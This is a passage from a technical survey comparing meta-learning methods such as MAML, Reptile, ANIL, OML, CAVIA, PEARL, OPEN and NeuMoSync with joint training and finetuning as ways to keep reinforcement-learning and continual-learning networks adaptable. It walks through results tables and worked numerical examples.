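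The same paper contains the best theoretical reason to hope that meta-learning improves trainability. Suppose the inner loop sees two batches from the same task, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the starting weights. Let $G$ be the gradient of the average loss over tasks, which joint training would follow, and let $D$ be half the gradient of the average inner product $\langle g_1, g_2 \rangle$. For small $\alpha$, the average outer-loop gradients are approximately

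$$\text{MAML: } G - 2\alpha D, \qquad \text{first-order MAML: } G - \alpha D, \qquad \text{Reptile: } 2G - \alpha D.$$

Descending along any of these lowers the average loss and raises the inner product between gradients from different batches of a task, making them agree more. If $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the inner product is 0.6, and a step with learning rate 0.1 on the first batch lowers the loss on the second by about 0.06. Lyle and colleagues found the opposite in networks that had lost plasticity, where reducing the error on one input increased it on another. Meta-learning discourages such conflicts, most strongly in MAML and least in Reptile. However, the approximation holds only when the inner loop moves the weights very little, and it covers only gradients on the training tasks at the starting weights. Gradients may still conflict on an unfamiliar task or after a long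 period of finetuning.

### MAML on simulated robots

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on policies with two hidden layers of 100 units. In one task, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, which moves in a plane, must run either forwards or backwards. In another, a point must reach a hidden goal inside a square. The table gives the average return after each gradient step in a new context. The comparison method kept all the weights fixed and adapted only a few extra inputs to the network.

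| Gradient steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, MAML | −50.7 | 293.2 | 313.5 | 315.7 |
| Half-cheetah, extra inputs only | −40.5 | −44.1 | −38.3 | −42.5 |
| Moving point, MAML | −40.4 | −11.7 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| Moving point, extra inputs only | −42.4 | −13.9 | −5.2 | −3.2 |

On the half-cheetah, the first finetuning step produced 94% of the improvement. MAML had trained the starting point to do well after exactly one finetuning step, but the policy kept improving with more steps. Adapting only the extra inputs was enough for the moving point but did not help on the half-cheetah.

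Finn and colleagues also finetuned a policy pretrained jointly on all the tasks, and trained another from random weights. On the running tasks, which set target speeds or directions and included a four-legged robot, MAML substantially outperformed both within the few gradient steps tested. Joint pretraining was sometimes even worse than random weights. Over so few steps, the jointly trained policy showed a loss of plasticity in the broad sense, but the test was too short to tell whether it would have caught up.

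The design of these tasks puts joint training at a disadvantage. The half-cheetah's observations don't indicate which direction earns the reward, so a policy trained on both directions has to compromise between opposite movements. Sine wave prediction is a simpler example of the same problem. Each task is a wave with a random height and phase, and the waves average to a flat line at zero, so a jointly trained network learns to output zero everywhere. Nichol and colleagues note that networks trained with MAML and Reptile also output about zero before finetuning, but have hidden features that let them learn a new wave quickly. In Finn and colleagues' version, after ten finetuning steps on five data points from a new wave, the squared error was 0.35 for MAML and 2.19 for a jointly trained network.

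### Does adaptation change the representation?

A MAML policy might improve greatly in one step because its hidden layers are unusually easy to change, or because its features already suit the new task and only the output layer has to change. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested these two explanations, mainly on MiniImageNet.

Raghu and colleagues first trained networks with standard MAML, then froze all the layers except the head while the networks adapted to new classes. Freezing reduced accuracy only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. In a second test, they let all the layers adapt and compared each layer's activations before and after. They measured similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which gives a score from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by differences that a linear transformation can undo.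 The hidden layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. Both patterns had appeared by round 10,000 of the 30,000 training rounds.

They then removed the inner loop for the hidden layers altogether, during training as well as testing. The resulting method, ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), trains the hidden layers only through the outer loop. It came close to MAML on MiniImageNet and did slightly better on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. It also worked for policies. These are average returns over three random initialisations:

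| Task | MAML | ANIL |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, direction | 170.4 ± 21.0 | 363.2 ± 14.8 |
| Half-cheetah, speed | −139.0 ± 18.9 | −120.9 ± 6.3 |
| Moving point | −20.3 ± 3.2 | −20.1 ± 2.3 |

ANIL's large lead in the first row is less impressive given that MAML scored far below the 293 that Finn and colleagues had reported after one step. Raghu and colleagues, who used different code, suggest that results may vary greatly with the initial weights. Still, the table shows that a policy can adapt to these tasks without changing its hidden layers.

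These results undercut a common argument for meta-learning as a remedy for lost plasticity. If a meta-trained network adapts quickly because its features already fit the new task, its success is weak evidence that those features could change if necessary. A robot might do well in every new maze because it has learned to detect walls and openings, but be unable to learn from a new camera that scrambles the image.

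The results don't show that the hidden layers had become rigid, either. The networks took only ten small gradient steps on each new image task, which would not change the hidden layers of most networks very much, and the tasks required little change to them. A test for rigidity would need contexts in which the old features are useless, such as Juliani and Ash's mazes with shuffled pixels. It would finetune a MAML policy, a jointly trained policy and a freshly initialized one in such a context for a long time, and measure how well copies of each fit random targets. Neither Finn and colleagues nor Raghu and colleagues ran such an experiment. A meta-trained network is also trained for a very long time, so it may have accumulated dead units and large weights like any other network.

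Joint training had the same problem on MiniImageNet as on the half-cheetah. Raghu and colleagues compared features from different kinds of training by matching each new image to the labelled example with the most similar features. With one example per class, features from MAML reached 48.4% accuracy, features from ordinary classification of all the training classes 39.7%, and random features 32.9%. Features from joint training on the five-class tasks reached 26.5%, less than random features. In those tasks, the first output might stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next, so a shared head received contradictory targets. Joint training damaged the features when the network couldn't tell which task it was facing, but it might do much better when the observations reveal the task.

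### OML: meta-learning a representation and then fixing it

If reusable features are the main benefit of meta-learning, an obvious next step is to train the features for reuse and then freeze them. Javed and White (2019) introduced such a method, OML (online-aware meta-learning), in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*. They wanted a network to learn from a stream of examples, one at a time and in order, without overwriting what it had learned earlier.

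OML divides the network into a representation with weights $\theta$ and a prediction network with weights $W$. Each round of meta-training has two parts:

1. Take a stream of $k$ examples, sorted so that all the examples of one class come before those of the next. Update $W$ after each example, with $\theta$ fixed.
2. Measure the final network's error on examples from the whole problem, including the earliest classes, and change $\theta$ to reduce it.

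In symbols, if $U$ stands for the $k$ updates on the stream $S$, the objective is

$$\min_{W, \theta} \sum_i \sum_S L_i\big(U(W, \theta, S)\big).$$

MAML's inner loop typically uses a mixed batch from one task, so it doesn't capture how learning from new examples can overwrite what was learned from old ones. OML's inner loop reproduces this forgetting, and its outer loop penalises representations that allow it. Meta-training on long streams takes a lot of computation. Javed and White differentiated through 400 updates for sine waves, but for streams of up to 1,000 Omniglot images they used an approximation that differentiated through only five updates at a time.

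After meta-training, each network was trained in a single pass on characters it had never seen. The two fixed representations differ only in how they were trained. The third network was first trained on the training characters in the ordinary way, and all its weights could change as it learned the new ones. The table shows accuracy on unseen images of the new characters.

| What learns from the stream | 50 classes, one at a time | 100 classes, five at a time |
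|---|---|---|
| All weights of a pretrained network | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| Prediction network on a fixed, pretrained representation | 21.2% | 11.8% |
| Prediction network on a fixed OML representation | 64.7% | 55.3% |

Even when the same images arrived in random order, which removes most of the overwriting, the network that could update all its weights reached only 54.0% on the first problem, while the network with the OML representation reached 75.1%. The OML features therefore also made learning faster.

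OML's representation was sparse: an average image activated 3.8% of its 2,304 units, or about 88, compared with 38% for the pretrained representation. When few units respond to any one image, learning that image changes few of the weights that matter for other images. None of OML's units were dead, while 3% of the pretrained ones were. The count of dead units is a better measure of this network's health than the fraction of active units, because a fraction as low as 0.038 is usually a warning sign.

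OML keeps its representation fixed after meta-training, so it doesn't address the problem of rigid hidden layers. Javed and White also tried meta-learning a starting point for the whole network, as MAML does, and letting every layer adapt to the stream, but this didn't work well. Their results favour features that work without further changes to the hidden layers, and such features help only while new contexts resemble the ones in meta-training. Their experiments covered prediction and classification. Estimating the value of a fixed policy fits the same framework, but they didn't test the harder case of a policy that changes its own data as it learns.

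### Joint training and finetuning on games and robot tasks

MAML's early successes came on tasks that a policy could not identify from its observations. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) instead studied tasks that a policy could recognise from a single image. They compared finetuning after joint training with finetuning after Reptile and with training from random weights.

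The first experiment used CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen. Policies were trained with PPO for 100 million steps on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, then finetuned for 2 million steps on each of 20 new levels. Joint training gave the fastest learning and the highest final return at every number of training levels. Reptile policies also improved during finetuning, but less. Training on more levels helped, and gave the jointly trained policy a clear advantage over one trained from scratch.

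These results count against Reptile as Mandi and colleagues ran it, with three PPO iterations in each inner loop, but they don't isolate the quality of its starting point. The Reptile policies had also learned the training levels less well:

| Average reward on the training levels | 100 levels | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 9.7 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Reptile | 9.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

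With 1,000 levels or more, Reptile may have needed more training or different settings. The comparison is still fair for someone with a fixed training budget, because both methods used the same number of steps.

The second experiment used RLBench, in which a robot arm does household tasks such as taking the lid off a saucepan and gets a reward only for finishing. Mandi and colleagues held out one of 11 tasks and trained on the other ten, with five demonstrations for each. They repeated this for five held-out tasks. With no demonstrations of the new task, joint training and Reptile performed about equally well after finetuning, and both did far better than training from scratch, which had little chance of finding the reward. One or two demonstrations helped training from scratch a lot, but helped the pretrained policies much less. Some of the benefit of pretraining appeared before any finetuning.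 The jointly trained policy pressed an unfamiliar button in 63% of attempts and picked up a cup in 36%, but it never lifted the saucepan lid.

On Atari, agents trained on up to ten games for a million steps and then had 100,000 steps in each of five new games. Training from random weights was competitive with every other method. With ten training games, Reptile did better than training from random weights on Assault but worse on Ms. Pac-Man and Beam Rider. Finetuning the whole network worked about as well as keeping only its image-processing layers and giving the rest new random weights. The games probably had too little in common for either kind of pretraining to help, so this experiment doesn't show which is better.

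Mandi and colleagues found that PEARL and RL², two meta-learning methods that adapt without changing the policy's weights, did worse than finetuning wherever they were tested on new tasks. The study did not include full MAML. It also used few training tasks outside CoinRun, and the researchers warn that ten may be too few to learn the best representations for adaptation. They conclude that joint training followed by finetuning does at least as well as meta-learning on different kinds of tasks, and that it is simpler and takes less compute. They leave open whether meta-learning is better on variations of a single task, where it had had most of its successes.

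### Learning from a few demonstrations

In *Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation*, Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) studied such variations. They built 154 versions of three simulated bodies (a one-legged hopper, a half-cheetah and a two-legged walker) by changing the mass or length of a limb, the range of a joint, or the friction with the floor. They trained a policy for each version with SAC and recorded 100 demonstrations from it. A learner then had to imitate that policy from 1, 10, 25 or 50 demonstrations, with no practice of its own.

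Before imitation, the finetuned policy had trained with SAC on the unmodified body only. First-order MAML and joint training had used demonstrations from many versions of the body, but none from the category under test. If the test versions had altered friction, for example, the training versions had altered masses, lengths and joints. All the policies then trained for 20 passes through the new demonstrations. The table gives the average squared difference from the target policy's actions on the remaining demonstrations.

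| Body | 1 demonstration: finetuned / MAML | 10 demonstrations: finetuned / MAML | 50 demonstrations: finetuned / fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.014 / 0.011 | 0.004 / 0.009 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.030 / 0.028 | 0.013 / 0.019 |
| Walker | 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.018 / 0.016 | 0.007 / 0.012 |

(The 0.01 for MAML on the half-cheetah is probably a misprint, since it is lower than the error with ten demonstrations.)

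MAML clearly outperformed the finetuned policy with one demonstration and slightly outperformed it with ten. With 25 or 50, their average errors were practically identical. MAML had been trained on dozens of body versions, while the finetuned policy had been trained on only one. Part of MAML's advantage with few demonstrations may come from this variety rather than from its two loops. On the half-cheetah, MAML's error was already lower before any adaptation, at 0.44 compared with 0.64.

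Joint training is the better comparison for MAML because the two used the same data. With one demonstration, joint training matched or slightly outperformed MAML, and with 25 or 50, it was the best method. So even on variations of a single task, where meta-learning ought to do well, the outer loop gave no benefit over ordinary training on the same versions.

Patacchiola and colleagues also tried finetuning only the head. This worked less well than training a whole new network, although ANIL had adapted policies successfully this way. ANIL trains its hidden layers on many tasks to prepare them for finetuning the head, whereas the networks here had trained on a single body. Patacchiola and colleagues add that their networks had only two hidden layers, which may leave fewer general features to reuse. Finetuning only the head seems risky unless the first round of training was varied or designed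 for it.

With 50 demonstrations, the pretrained policies on average beat a policy trained from scratch on all three bodies, so at that budget there was no loss of plasticity for a remedy to correct. Imitation also avoids much of what makes reinforcement learning hard on a network, such as a critic's moving targets and data that change with the policy. These results are therefore good evidence about the value of a pretrained starting point, but weak evidence about loss of plasticity.

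### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have not made a stronger case for MAML. Atamuradov (2025), in *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark*, applied it to different kinds of robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door and sweeping an object. After 300 rounds, the adapted policies succeeded in 21.0% of attempts on the training tasks and 13.2% on five new ones. Nearly all the success on new tasks came from two that closely resembled training tasks. The arm closed a door in 42% of attempts after practising opening one, and swept an object into a hole in 20% after practising sweeping. It never succeeded at pulling a lever or placing an object on a shelf.

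As training continued, performance on the training tasks rose while performance on the new tasks levelled off and then fell slightly. The starting point was becoming specialised, as an ordinary policy can when it trains for too long on a few contexts. On two of the new tasks, returns rose after the first gradient step and then stalled or fell with the second and third, whereas Finn and colleagues found steady improvement on simpler tasks. The study was small, and its only baseline was an untrained network, so it doesn't show whether joint training would have done better.

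*Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the benchmark these tasks come from, also reports modest results for meta-learning on its mixed sets of tasks, and fewer difficulties when the contexts are variations of one task. Some newer methods do much better. *METTA* (2026), which uses a memory instead of a learned starting point, had success rates up to about 40 percentage points higher than its baselines on new kinds of Meta-World tasks.

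The most direct recent comparison with finetuning is *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026), though it doesn't test policies. It compares Reptile and first-order MAML with conventional training, finetuning all the networks on shifted data. The meta-learned networks usually did as well or better during the first five passes through the new data, and adapted more steadily when there was little of it. With larger networks and more data, the methods performed similarly. Neither meta-learning method was clearly better than the other. Patacchiola and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing MAML with plain finetuning, so the early advantage doesn't seem to be limited to imitation learning.

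Other recent work does not use meta-training. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests transfer by training one agent jointly on many tasks and then finetuning it on held-out environments, an approach Mandi and colleagues recommended as a baseline. In *NeuMoSync*, Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep a network adaptable over a long series of image tasks. They rejected meta-learning, which they considered computationally demanding and dependent on access to a full distribution of tasks. Instead, they added a small controller that adjusts how each unit responds, based on the current input and the unit's past activity, and trained it with the rest of the network by ordinary gradient descent. NeuMoSync preserved plasticity better than remedies such as L2 Init and ReDo, most clearly when the network had to memorise random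 labels.

Joint training on varied contexts is therefore the better default for a policy that will get thousands of updates in its new context, and it would be better to use the extra experience that MAML needs to train on more contexts. MAML or Reptile is worth trying if the robot can run only a few episodes in each new context, especially if contexts look alike but require different behaviour. A fair comparison would give a jointly trained policy the same total number of environment steps and continue finetuning well beyond the length of the inner loop to see whether meta-learning's early advantage lasts.

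## Adapting through context variables, memory or a learned update rule

MAML and Reptile let all of a policy's weights change in a new context. If those weights may have lost plasticity, an alternative is to freeze them and store context-specific information in a few extra inputs or a memory. Other methods keep training the weights but learn the update rule, or learn a controller that adjusts how each unit responds.

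### A few context variables

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning*, introduced CAVIA, which gives the policy a short list of extra inputs $\phi$. All the other weights, $\theta$, are the same in every context. Meta-training uses MAML's two loops, but each loop changes a different set of numbers. In context $i$, the inner loop starts from $\phi = 0$ and takes one gradient step on the extra inputs alone:

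$$\phi_i = \alpha \nabla_\phi J_i(\theta, \phi),$$

where $\alpha$ is the inner learning rate and $J_i$ the expected return. The outer loop then changes $\theta$ so that the average return of the adapted policies rises. In a new context, only the inner loop runs.

In an ordinary fully connected policy, the extra inputs $\phi$ feed the first hidden layer, which computes $g(Wx + V\phi + b)$ for an observation $x$. The term $V\phi$ is zero before adaptation and shifts the biases $b$ afterwards. CAVIA can therefore change when the first-layer units fire, but not which features of the observation they respond to. That may be enough to make a robot run backwards, but it does not let the network relearn its first layer when the camera image is scrambled.

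The outer loop can also compensate for a badly chosen inner learning rate by scaling the weights on the context variables. Suppose a single context variable feeds a unit through a weight $v$, and the return has gradient $d$ with respect to the unit's input. One inner step shifts that input by $\alpha v^2 d$, where $\alpha$ is the inner learning rate. A learning rate of 0.1 with $v = 2$ gives the same shift, $0.4d$, as a learning rate of 10 with $v = 0.2$. On sine waves, CAVIA worked over a wide range of inner learning rates, while MAML worked only in a narrow one.

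The waves differed in two ways, height and phase, and CAVIA needed about that many context variables. Its squared error was 0.84 with one variable, 0.21 with two and 0.19 with four. MAML adapted about 1,600 weights and had an error of 0.33, or 0.23 with four extra inputs. On the half-cheetah's direction and speed tasks, CAVIA adapted 50 parameters per context and MAML more than 10,000. CAVIA did better on both tasks after one gradient step, though MAML caught up on the speed task after three.

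Adapting only extra inputs had failed on the half-cheetah in Finn and colleagues' comparison. Their version also learned a starting value for those inputs, while CAVIA always starts them at zero and used an inner learning rate of 10. These differences may explain CAVIA's better result, but Zintgraf and colleagues tested the effect of a learned starting value only on sine waves.

CAVIA's meta-training on the half-cheetah took as many rounds and episodes as MAML's. The experimenter needs training contexts that vary in the same ways as the later ones, and a rough idea of how many ways there are. CAVIA avoids the need for plasticity in $\theta$ but does nothing to preserve it. If the context variables are insufficient, the experimenter has to finetune $\theta$, which long meta-training may have made rigid.

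### Neuromodulation for contexts that need different behaviour

A few inputs may be too weak a control when contexts require very different behaviour. Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021), in *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, suspected that ordinary networks adapt poorly in such cases because all their units play the same role, so a large change in behaviour requires changes throughout the network. They added a second, smaller group of units to each hidden layer to regulate the others, loosely modelled on chemicals such as dopamine in the brain. For an input $x$, the layer computes

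$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W^s x \otimes \tanh(W^m\,\text{ReLU}(W^g x))\big),$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The first factor is the ordinary input to the units, and the second is a control signal between −1 and 1 for each unit. If two units have ordinary inputs of 2 and −1, control signals of 0.5 give outputs of 1 and 0. Signals of −0.5 give 0 and 0.5, so a change of sign switches one unit off and the other on. When the context variables change, they can therefore change which units are active throughout the network.

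The team added these layers to CAVIA and to the policy in PEARL, a method described below. The layers made little difference on the moving point and the half-cheetah, but they improved results on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks. With CAVIA, they also improved results in a branching maze where the agent had to find one of several end points. Ordinary networks enlarged to the same number of weights did not perform as well. The hidden layers' activations also differed more between tasks in the maze, as the team had predicted.

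Each result came from only three seeds, and the improvement on unfamiliar tasks started from a low level. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also tested the neuromodulated networks on ML45, a version of Meta-World with 45 training tasks and five different test tasks. They describe the networks' success rate there as comparable to the 10% they obtained with RL², a memory-based method. The control signals come from weights that stay fixed after meta-training, so they too can only recombine what the network has already learned.

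### Inferring the context or remembering it

RL² adapts to a new context without changing the policy's weights. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries internal activations from one step to the next. At each step it receives the observation along with its previous action and reward. The activations also carry over between attempts in the same context, so in a maze they can record which turns were dead ends. During meta-training, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total return over several attempts. The network learns to explore first and then use what it found, and it adapts to a new context through this learned procedure instead of gradient descent.

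PEARL separates working out the context from acting in it. It is built on SAC and adds an inference network, which reads recorded steps $c$ from the current context and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid c)$ over a short vector $z$. The policy and critic receive a sample of $z$ as an extra input. The inference network learns by minimising

$$L_{\text{critic}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

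so $z$ should contain whatever helps to predict returns, and the second term keeps it close to a standard bell curve otherwise.

Each recorded step contributes a bell curve, and PEARL multiplies these curves. If four steps contribute curves with means of 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0, each with a variance of 1, their product has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.25. The agent starts with a guess about the context, acts on it for an episode, and narrows it down as it gathers experience.

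Both methods depend on new contexts resembling the training ones. Suppose all the training mazes had their exit on the left or the right, and $z$ came to encode which. In a maze where the robot first has to open a door, the inference network still outputs some value of $z$, and the policy can only respond with behaviour it learned for left and right exits. More experience doesn't fix this, because it can narrow PEARL's distribution over $z$ but no value of $z$ represents the new context. After 400 steps with the same variance of 1, the standard deviation of $z$ is 0.05. RL² has the equivalent problem, because its fixed weights determine what it can store in memory and how that affects its actions.

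This explanation fits the results, although no experiment here isolates it. Mandi and colleagues found that both methods did worse than finetuning in every test on new tasks, and RL²'s 10% on ML45 is similarly poor. Both methods need a broad set of training contexts and a full round of meta-training, though PEARL can reuse stored experience, which should reduce how much new interaction it needs. Neither method preserves the ability to train the weights, so the problem that the memory was meant to avoid returns in an unfamiliar context.

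### Replay as an input to a Transformer

A memory can also be combined with weights that keep learning. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) stored the 100 most recent examples and gave them to the network as input, with their answers, alongside a new example without one. The network took a gradient step only on its error for the new example, whereas off-policy methods normally use stored experience as training data.

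They tested this on three series of tasks, with 20 seeds each. The first was a regression problem that changed slightly every 10,000 examples, 1,000 times in all. In the second, the network classified handwritten digits in 7,000 tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a new way. In the third, the network estimated values in 5,000 randomly generated chains of ten states.

An ordinary network without the stored examples got worse over each series. A Transformer, which uses attention to compare all the columns of its input with one another, improved with more tasks. On the digits, it eventually became more accurate than the ordinary network, with about 70,000 weights compared with 8 million. Neither an ordinary nor a recurrent network showed clear signs of learning when given the stored examples in the two series where the researchers tried this.

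The researchers conjecture that the Transformer had learned to learn in context, meaning that it worked out each task from the stored examples without needing to change its weights. (Language models do something similar with examples in a prompt.) A simplified attention layer shows how this could work. Suppose the stored pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the new input is 1.5. The layer multiplies each $y_i$ by the product of $x_i$ and the new input, adds the results, and scales the sum by 0.2:

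$$0.2 \times (3 \times 1 \times 1.5 + 6 \times 2 \times 1.5) = 4.5.$$

This is the correct answer for $y = 3x$, and one step of gradient descent from a weight of zero would give the same answer. If the task changes to $y = -x$ and the stored pairs become (1, −1) and (2, −2), the same calculation gives −1.5 without any change to the layer's own weights.

The improvement over time fits this explanation, since a general procedure would take many tasks to learn. The other evidence is weaker. The Transformer consisted only of attention layers, so it had no ReLU units that could become inactive, and on the regression problem its learning rate was 100 times lower than the ordinary network's. Either difference could have protected it from losing plasticity. The other networks' failure adds little evidence, because a network that never learns cannot show whether stored examples preserve plasticity.

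Comparing against the same Transformer without stored examples would not be fair either. Its input would be a single column with nothing to compare it to, and this kind of network then computes only a linear function. A better control would use stored examples from unrelated tasks.

Razavi Rohani and colleagues trained an image Transformer on a series of tasks with random labels, without stored examples in its input. Its accuracy averaged 60.4% over the whole series but only 47.2% over the last tenth of the tasks, so attention alone does not prevent plasticity loss. This evidence is indirect, because the network also had ordinary hidden layers and random labels are a different kind of task.

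A direct test would freeze the Transformer's weights after several hundred tasks and fill its memory with examples from a new one. If the conjecture is right, the error should fall as the memory fills, and scrambling the stored answers should raise it again. Fitting a copy of the network to random targets would then show whether its weights had remained plastic or the network had adapted without needing them to be. Wang and colleagues ran neither test and describe in-context learning as one possible explanation.

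The method needs no separate meta-training and no signal that the task has changed. But the computation required for attention grows with the square of the number of stored examples. After the task changes, the memory contains misleading examples until new ones replace them, which takes 1% of each task in the regression problem and 20% in the value-estimation problem. The value-estimation problem involved no choice of actions, so the study doesn't show whether the method would work for a policy.

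### OPEN, a learned optimiser

The update rule is another thing an experimenter can learn. Adam applies the same formula to every weight, whatever the state of the unit it feeds. Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, replaced it with a small neural network called OPEN, which computes the update for each of the agent's weights separately. Its inputs are:

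- the weight's current value, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients;
- how far training as a whole has progressed, and how far the agent has got through its current batch of experience;
- the position of the weight's layer in the network;
- the dormancy score of the unit that the weight feeds, as defined by Sokar and colleagues.

For weight $i$, OPEN outputs three numbers, $m_i$, $e_i$ and $\delta_i$, and computes

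$$\hat{u}_i = \alpha_1 m_i \exp(\alpha_2 e_i) + \alpha_3 \delta_i \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and each $\alpha$ is 0.001. The noise applies only to the policy, since the critic has no need to explore. OPEN then subtracts the average update from every update, for stability, and subtracts the result from the weights.

Adam soon stops changing the incoming weights of a ReLU unit that never fires. OPEN can keep changing them because its inputs include the unit's dormancy score. If $\delta_i$ stays at 2, each update adds noise of size 0.002. This noise typically moves each weight by a net 0.4 over the roughly 39,000 updates of a training run on one of the study's small Atari-like games, which could be enough to make the unit fire again.

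Meta-training uses an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients through the agent's training:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of OPEN's weights.
2. Use each copy to train an agent from random weights with PPO.
3. Rank the copies by their agents' final returns.
4. Move OPEN's weights towards the copies that ranked highest, and repeat.

The inner loop can therefore be an entire training run, which would be impractical for MAML. This requires a very large number of complete runs, which took on the order of one month on a single GPU. By comparison, VeLO, an earlier general-purpose learned optimiser, took 4,000 months of specialised processor time. OPEN also uses more memory than Adam. Its smaller version stores 14 numbers for each of the agent's weights, compared with two for Adam.

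Goldie and colleagues first meta-trained separate optimisers for four of the small games and a simulated four-legged robot. In three of the games, OPEN clearly beat all the other optimisers, including Adam. When they trained one optimiser on all four games, OPEN was the only learned optimiser to score higher overall than Adam, even though they had tuned Adam for each game. An optimiser meta-trained on simple grid mazes beat Adam in six unfamiliar sets of mazes. It also worked in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with completely different rules, where it did only slightly worse than Adam tuned for that game.

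To see which inputs mattered, they removed each in turn and meta-trained 17 new optimisers on a shortened version of one game. Without the dormancy score, returns fell drastically and many more units became dormant. Removing the layer position or the noise also increased dormancy. But meta-training rewards only the final return, so reviving units that the agent does not need brings no reward. One would expect OPEN to reduce dormancy only where dormancy limits performance, and a low count of dormant units does not by itself show that the optimiser works.

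Unlike CAVIA and PEARL, OPEN is designed to preserve plasticity. The experimenter needs training environments that resemble the later ones, and must fix the length of training in advance because OPEN's progress inputs depend on it. In the experiments, all agents started from random weights and learned either one environment or a fixed distribution of mazes. To use OPEN for finetuning, it would make sense to include a change of context in every meta-training run, so that meta-training rewards keeping the agent able to learn after the change.

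### Other ways to find an update rule

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of producing such rules: evolving a neural network, distilling the evolved network into another network or a mathematical formula, and asking a language model to propose rules as code. They applied these methods to learned optimisers and to two learned replacements for parts of the reinforcement learning algorithm itself. The table shows the results for OPEN in its original form, which has a memory for each weight, and in a simpler form without that memory.

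| Method | Experience needed | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolve a neural network | A lot | Worked well | Good in the training games, less so elsewhere |
| Distil it into a network of the same size | No more | Sometimes better in new environments | Poor |
| Distil it into a formula | No more | Failed | Not attempted |
| Language model proposals | Little | Failed | Better than evolution in new environments |

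Distillation failed for the original OPEN, probably because the copies trained on sequences of at most 100 updates, while a real training run can have tens of thousands. A formula for the original OPEN would have needed more than 380 variables.

The language model's success with the original OPEN casts some doubt on the value of the extra inputs. The model started from Adam, and its best proposed rule stayed very close to it. The rule ignored dormancy and used only one extra input, the layer position, to give each layer its own learning rate. Yet it outperformed the evolved optimiser in environments outside meta-training, apparently because the evolved optimiser had become too specialised. The comparison was not quite equal, because the proposed rule used a learning rate tuned for each environment and OPEN had no such tuning.

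Goldie and colleagues recommend having a language model propose the rule when it has few, easily understood inputs and there is a good existing rule to start from. For rules with many inputs, they recommend evolving a network. They used o3-mini, which is much weaker than the language models of late 2026, so the second recommendation may be out of date. They also meta-trained each rule only once, because meta-training takes a lot of compute.

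### NeuMoSync and control of individual units

NeuMoSync, which Razavi Rohani and colleagues designed as an alternative to meta-learning, leaves the optimiser unchanged and alters how each unit responds. Alongside the main weights $\theta$, it keeps a slowly moving average of them, $\bar\theta$. After each update, the average moves 0.1% of the way towards the current weights, so half of an old value fades in about 700 updates. For every unit and every input, a controller outputs four numbers:

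- $a_1$ and $a_2$ set how much the unit relies on its current and averaged weights, giving it working weights of $a_1\theta + a_2\bar\theta$;
- $a_3$ is the slope of the activation function for negative inputs;
- $a_4$ is a constant added to the output.

For example, a unit with a single current weight of 0.8, an averaged weight of 0.5, $a_1 = 0.5$ and $a_2 = 0.4$ has a working weight of $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. For an input of −1 and a slope of 0.2, the activation is −0.12, whereas a ReLU would output zero and receive no gradient. Adding $a_4 = 0.1$ gives a final output of −0.02.

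The controller bases these numbers on the current input, each unit's position and recent activity, and a few learned features of the unit. It applies the same function to every unit. Replacing the controller with an ordinary network that didn't share a function across units lowered average accuracy on random labels from 64.7% to 47.5%.

The comparison with meta-learning included MAML and ANML, which meta-learns a network that switches another network's activations on and off. Both had 1,000 rounds of meta-training on the task distribution. MAML also returned to its meta-learned weights at the start of each task, so damage could not build up from one task to the next. NeuMoSync had no meta-training and no such reset. The table shows average final accuracy and includes continual backpropagation as an example of an ordinary remedy.

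| Series of tasks | NeuMoSync | MAML | ANML | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 74.4% | 60.4% | 47.2% | 69.2% |
| Digits with random labels | 58.7% | 20.2% | 12.3% | 36.4% |
| Photographs with random labels | 64.7% | 21.6% | 14.3% | 38.2% |
| Photographs with swapped class labels | 92.8% | 92.4% | 30.4% | 90.1% |
| New classes from CIFAR-100 | 78.7% | 75.3% | 80.1% | 72.4% |
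| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 86.4% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 83.2% |

NeuMoSync's lead is largest on random labels, where the tasks share no solution that MAML could start near. When tasks introduce new classes of real images, useful features carry over between tasks. ANML does better than NeuMoSync on both series of this kind, and MAML does better on Tiny ImageNet.

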